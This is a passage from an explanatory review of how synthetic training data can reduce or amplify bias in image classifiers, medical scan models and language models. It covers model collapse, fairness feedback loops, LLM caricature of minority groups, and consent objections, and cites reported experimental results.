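Qraitem and colleagues' solution is to train a classifier on balanced synthetic pictures first, then fine-tune it on the real ones. They tested this on SpuCo Animals, a set of photographs in which the background usually predicts the type of dog or bird. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as big dogs indoors.

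| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% |
| Balanced synthetic set added to the real pictures | 48.9% |
| Synthetic pictures added to even out the groups | 59.5% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% |

They also ran a control on photographs of celebrities, where the classifier had to detect smiles and most of the smiling people were one gender. Without synthetic pictures, worst-group accuracy was 58.9%. Pretraining on synthetic pictures with the same skew as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced synthetic pictures raised it to 82.3%. Nearly half of the total gain came from the extra pretraining, and the rest came from balancing the synthetic pictures.

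Fine-tuning a classifier on skewed real photographs can bring some of the bias back. To limit this, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer on real data, leaving the features learned from synthetic images unchanged (*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*). They also fine-tuned the generator on the photographs in each group so its images looked more like the real data.

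Their most useful comparison is with GroupDRO, a method that uses no synthetic data and instead focuses training on the group for which the model performs worst. The two tasks were recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and recognising gender in UTKFace, where the team had arranged the data so that most women were adults and most men were children. In a second version of each dataset, 99.9% of the pictures followed the usual pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

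| Method | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% skewed | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| GroupDRO, real data only | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Synthetic, standard generator | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, fine-tuned generators | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

When the data contained a reasonable number of real examples of a group, GroupDRO worked better than synthetic pictures. When the group had almost disappeared, GroupDRO had too few examples to learn from, and synthetic pictures worked far better. Synthetic pictures also lowered average accuracy on the original CelebA data, from 94.9% with ordinary training to 88.4% with the fine-tuned generators. Reweighting the real data is therefore the better first step, unless the group is nearly absent.

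The order of training can vary. *AIM-Fair* (2025) starts with a biased classifier trained on real photographs, then fine-tunes selected parts of it on balanced synthetic images. This improved fairness on CelebA and UTKFace while maintaining performance, and it worked better than fine-tuning the whole model. Training on real and synthetic images in separate stages, and limiting which parts of the model the second stage can change, may matter more than which images come first.

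### Medical scans

In medicine, missed diagnoses are a clear measure of harm. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT slices (single cross-sections from a scan). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate slices for a given age, sex and diagnosis, then made 2,000 for each of 20 combinations.

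They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative results, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A perfect classifier scores one, and guessing scores about zero. The table gives the average score across ten age and sex groups and the worst group's score.

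| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real slices, balanced by diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 500 real, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic and all real, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

A classifier pretrained on synthetic slices and then fine-tuned on 585 real ones (1% of the real training set) beat both classifiers trained only on real data. A classifier trained on nearly the same data in a single mixture did much worse. Mixing helped when real slices were plentiful, but it helped the worst group less than the two-stage method did. The balance of patients in the synthetic data also mattered. When the synthetic slices copied the real data's mix of patients, the two-stage classifier had a lower average score than the one trained on all the real slices, however many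 real slices the team used for fine-tuning.

However, the claim that this method needs only 1% of the real data is misleading. The generator had learned from another 62,829 real slices, which the classifiers trained on real data never saw. Those slices appear to include the classifiers' test slices, so the synthetic slices may have passed on information about the test. A fairer experiment would train the generator and the real-data classifiers on the same patients, and test all the classifiers on different patients.

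The balance across ages is also uncertain. A separate classifier identified the requested age band in only about a third of the synthetic slices, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing. Either the generator often drew the wrong age or the classifier was bad at judging age from a CT slice.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), mostly avoids the problem with extra data. Its generator and classifier learned from the same collection of 201,055 chest X-rays, though the generator also used cases with uncertain diagnoses. On 17,723 X-rays from a different source, adding synthetic images raised a standard measure of accuracy by 5.2% on average and narrowed the gap between the sexes by 44.6%.

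Counterfactual editing has had a smaller effect. Uwaeze and colleagues introduced underdiagnosis of particular age and sex groups into a set of pneumonia X-rays, then added versions of each X-ray with the patient's apparent age or sex changed. This narrowed the gap in missed diagnoses between groups by 9% on average and 23% at most. The classifiers also missed fewer cases in two outside collections. But the bias was artificial, and real underdiagnosis may follow a less regular pattern.

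Synthetic scans can also lose medical detail. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a set of 565,154 synthetic chest X-rays balanced by sex, age and race or ethnicity. Existing classifiers recognised the intended diseases less well in the generator's images than in real ones, scoring 0.81 rather than 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. If a synthetic scan loses a faint sign of disease but keeps its label, a classifier trained on it learns from a mislabelled example.

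### Why generators are harder to correct

Synthetic data succeeded most clearly when the task had right answers and the researchers knew the relevant characteristic in advance. Most of the classifiers also finished their training on real data, which corrected for the differences between synthetic and real images. This final step isn't essential, since Hirota and colleagues, Howard and colleagues, and *AIM-Fair* got improvements without it.

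The same method can't easily be used for an image generator. Real photographs show a classifier what blond hair or pneumonia looks like, and the developer can limit what else it learns from them. But a generator also learns the proportions in its photographs, such as the share of engineers who are women. A final round of training on ordinary web pictures could therefore restore the old proportions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a similar effect in CLIP, whose overall tendency to favour men shifted towards that of the data it was trained on last.

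## Can synthetic data make bias worse?

Synthetic data can make bias worse, most clearly when models train repeatedly on generated material that nobody has balanced or checked. This can happen by accident, because web crawls now collect text and pictures that earlier models produced. It can also happen when a developer generates examples of a missing group to add diversity, if the generator portrays that group stereotypically.

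### How common patterns crowd out rare ones

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example in *Data Feedback Loops* of pictures of women who work in healthcare. Twice as many are nurses as doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If people post their pictures with these labels and a developer collects them to train the next model, the share of pictures labeled "nurse" in the data rises above two-thirds. A model that chose labels at random, in the proportions it had learned, would keep the share at two-thirds.

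Common chatbot settings favour likely text, though chatbots don't always choose the most likely word. As *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out, even a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would, with these settings, write too much of what was already common in it.

Rare things can also disappear by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweighting the die to match those ten rolls. It will never land on 2 again. In general, a group that makes up a share q of the data will be missing from a random sample of M items with probability

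(1 − q)^M

For a group with a 1% share and a sample of 200, that is about 13%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, first loses rare patterns and later produces output that has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. In the paper's simplest mathematical case, only one category eventually survives, and each category's chance of surviving equals its original share. A group that starts at 5% therefore has a 95% chance of vanishing. With billions of items this would take an enormous number of generations, so for large corpora the tendency of models to produce likely text is probably the more urgent problem.

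Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They note that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, but they did not measure bias.

### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

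Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether synthetic data makes bias worse in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 27,752 real biographies, spread evenly across 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

The model generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so almost half of the average text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies and wrote an entire new one.

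After each round, the model read real biographies it had not trained on and chose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is

gap = √[ average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)² ]

The team also ran a control that kept training on the human biographies. The table matches the three versions by number of extra rounds and includes their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

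| Extra rounds | Human text: gap / MMLU | Seeded: gap / MMLU | Few-shot: gap / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

With seeded generation, the score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 on a second test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to stereotypes about different gender groups. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose at first but ended slightly below where it began.

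Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse appear. One of those signs is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. With seeded generation, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and it also improved in the control, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at predicting anything else.

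MMLU is a more useful check. After one seeded round, the gap had grown by 2.7 points but the MMLU score had hardly changed, which supports their conclusion. However, the gap then stayed almost level until the fourth round, while the MMLU score had fallen by more than six points by the third.

The control makes the case stronger than this timing suggests. After four extra rounds, the model trained on human text had lost nearly as much general knowledge as the seeded model, but its gender gap had not grown. Most of the lost knowledge was therefore due to repeated training on a small set of biographies, while the synthetic text seems to have increased the bias with little further loss of knowledge. A developer who watched only MMLU could have missed that increase.

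The gap narrowed under few-shot training because the model was failing. By the fifth round its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and random guesses don't differ systematically between men and women. When each round started from an earlier model instead of the latest one, few-shot training left MMLU at 37.3 and the gap at 18.9.

Some changes in individual professions followed the stereotype. The model had been nine points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and after five seeded rounds it was 43 points better. Other gaps fluctuated between rounds. For physicians, the gap in favour of men was 44 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth. The team gives one result for each setting, so chance may explain some of the movement. A much larger model might also behave differently.

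### Groups that vanish from pictures

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators, each on the previous one's pictures. With CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the share of the gender they treated as the minority fell to zero within ten generations. With FairFace, a more evenly mixed set, the pictures deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. With a set of coloured digits, the output drifted towards something like an 8, and whichever category contained the 8s grew. Developers therefore can't assume that the group that was largest at the start will always end up dominant.

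The damage can also be hard to detect if each model is tested only against the previous model's labels. Wyllie and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. On the coloured digits, accuracy measured against the original data fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. Measured against the previous classifier's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the groups appeared to be treated almost equally.

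They then tried to reverse the drift by choosing each training batch deliberately. Suppose a batch has 100 places, shared equally between four combinations of group and label. The program draws 125 generated items and tries to find 25 of each combination. If one combination makes up 8% of the output, the program will find about ten examples, use them all, and fill the remaining places at random. That combination's share rises from 8% of the output to at least 10% of the batch, and the next generator is trained on this higher share.

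Selecting pictures this way while training the generators preserved the smaller groups better than doing so only for the classifiers. But in CelebA it did not produce equal shares, and in FairFace the generators made too few pictures of the rarest combinations of race, age and gender for the program to select. Selection can't bring back people the generator no longer depicts, and it reuses the same few synthetic pictures of a small group, which may expose that group to more of the generator's mistakes.

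### Keeping real data

Including real data in training slows these effects. Wyllie and colleagues found that collapse was much slower when half of the training data was real. Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation and saw only a minor loss of quality. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Earlier work described in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) reached a stricter conclusion, that each generation needs enough fresh real data.

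Taori and Hashimoto calculated a limit for bias. Suppose that in each round people add m new examples and the latest model labels k more, and that training adds at most δ to whatever bias the data already have. However many rounds follow, the total increase is no more than

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is two percentage points and people supply half of the new examples, bias can rise by at most four points. If people supply a tenth, the limit is 20 points. In the experiments, toxic language increased more slowly when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most likely sentence.

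The limit applies only to *added* bias. A corpus of human text that links engineers with men will still do so, however carefully a developer keeps synthetic text out. Developers also have to be able to distinguish human text from synthetic text. Google researchers once watermarked their machine translations because they worried about training on them later.

### Recycling and targeted augmentation

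This is consistent with the experiments in which synthetic data reduced bias, because the developers in those experiments decided what to add. If a developer asks a model only for pictures of engineers, the results reflect the model's learned associations, but the developer can instead ask for equal numbers of men and women. Counterfactual copies also keep most of the original human-written text. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes a more formal approach, in which a generator learns from unfair data under constraints that make its output satisfy a chosen definition of fairness.

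The risk increases as the developer leaves more to the generator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on another model's text can learn an exaggerated version of that model's social biases. Llama's failure to reduce bias by rewriting toxic sentences may be a mild example of this. A developer who wants the benefits of synthetic data should generate it from real examples, keep those examples in the corpus, set each group's share in advance, and test the result on data that people produced. Training each new generator on the previous one's output removes most of these safeguards.

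### Can a model speak for a minority?

Synthetic data can include each group in the right proportion and still portray its members unconvincingly. A developer who lacks text by blind or non-binary people might ask a language model to write some. Wang and colleagues found that the result can resemble an outsider's imitation.

Synthetic data also varies too little. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per group from each model, and on nearly every measure the models' answers were more alike than people's. When the models wrote as non-binary people, they often complained that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated lives, and one of them uses both "he" and "they". Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output didn't solve this, because the text became gibberish before its meaning varied as much as that of the human answers. GPT-4 also opened some answers with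 "Hey girl!" when writing as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man.

Those models date from 2023, but later work has found similar problems. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated copies of people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outputs. *SimBench* (2025) found that models were worse at predicting the answers of specific groups than those of whole populations, especially when the groups were defined by how religious they are. It used the questions on which groups differ most, so the problem may be smaller on other questions.

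*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that models caricature groups rather than flatten them. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among simulated ones.

The two findings are compatible, because

share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

A model can caricature groups by making the members of each one answer almost alike. If the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, differences between groups account for 10% of the total. If the model reduces the variation within groups to 0.5, that share rises to 67%, even though the groups are no further apart.

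Models can also make unwelcome assumptions about what members of a group are like. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people from personality test results. When the researchers set psychoticism (a trait linked to hostility and impulsiveness) to its maximum, several models overrepresented LGBTQ+ and non-binary people. A developer who only counted identities in that text might see the high numbers as good representation and miss the association with psychoticism.

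These studies compare simulated people with real ones and don't train new models on the results. But a large amount of such text in a corpus would probably teach a model the caricature. Invented personas are safer when used to add variety where identity doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues got as wide a range of answers from personas with random hobbies and pets as from ones defined by race or gender.

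### Consent and the appearance of inclusion

In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) make two objections to synthetic data that would hold even if its technical quality improved. One of the researchers had built synthetic datasets to test facial recognition software, and that work prompted the paper.

They call their first objection "diversity-washing", which means answering criticism of a dataset by adding only superficial diversity. When they asked a commercial face generator for people of random race, it returned mostly White men and women. The software had no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. The 100,000 synthetic people in Microsoft's FaceSynthetics derive from 511 scans, of which only 30 were of Black men. If Microsoft used every scan equally often, nearly 6,000 faces would derive from those 30 men. Counting the faces would suggest far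 more variety than the scans contain.

The other objection is that synthetic data can undermine consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies such as the photo app Everalbum delete both deceptively collected data and the models trained on it. Its argument usually depends on showing that people did not properly consent. If a company trains a generator on those people's photographs and then trains a second model on the generator's output, the second model is much harder to trace back to the photographs. The people photographed also lose the chance to object or withdraw.

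The best reply is that synthetic data spares people from having their data collected. Whitney and Norman themselves point out that gathering data about a marginalised group can expose it to surveillance, and that facial recognition works better on people whose faces were in the training set. Someone may therefore have good reason to prefer that a developer invent a face rather than use theirs. Wang and colleagues likewise accept that simulation may be justified when taking part would distress people.

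This reply is convincing for data that a program builds from scratch or from scans of people who agreed to that use. It is much weaker for a generator trained on scraped photographs, because those photographs have already been collected. It also doesn't address the complaint about false inclusion, because when people's data isn't collected, someone else decides what they look like or would say.

Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, much as some already collect their own recordings. The communities could then reject caricatures before they entered a training corpus. But they would still need a generative model, and most of the capable ones were trained on data collected without asking those communities.
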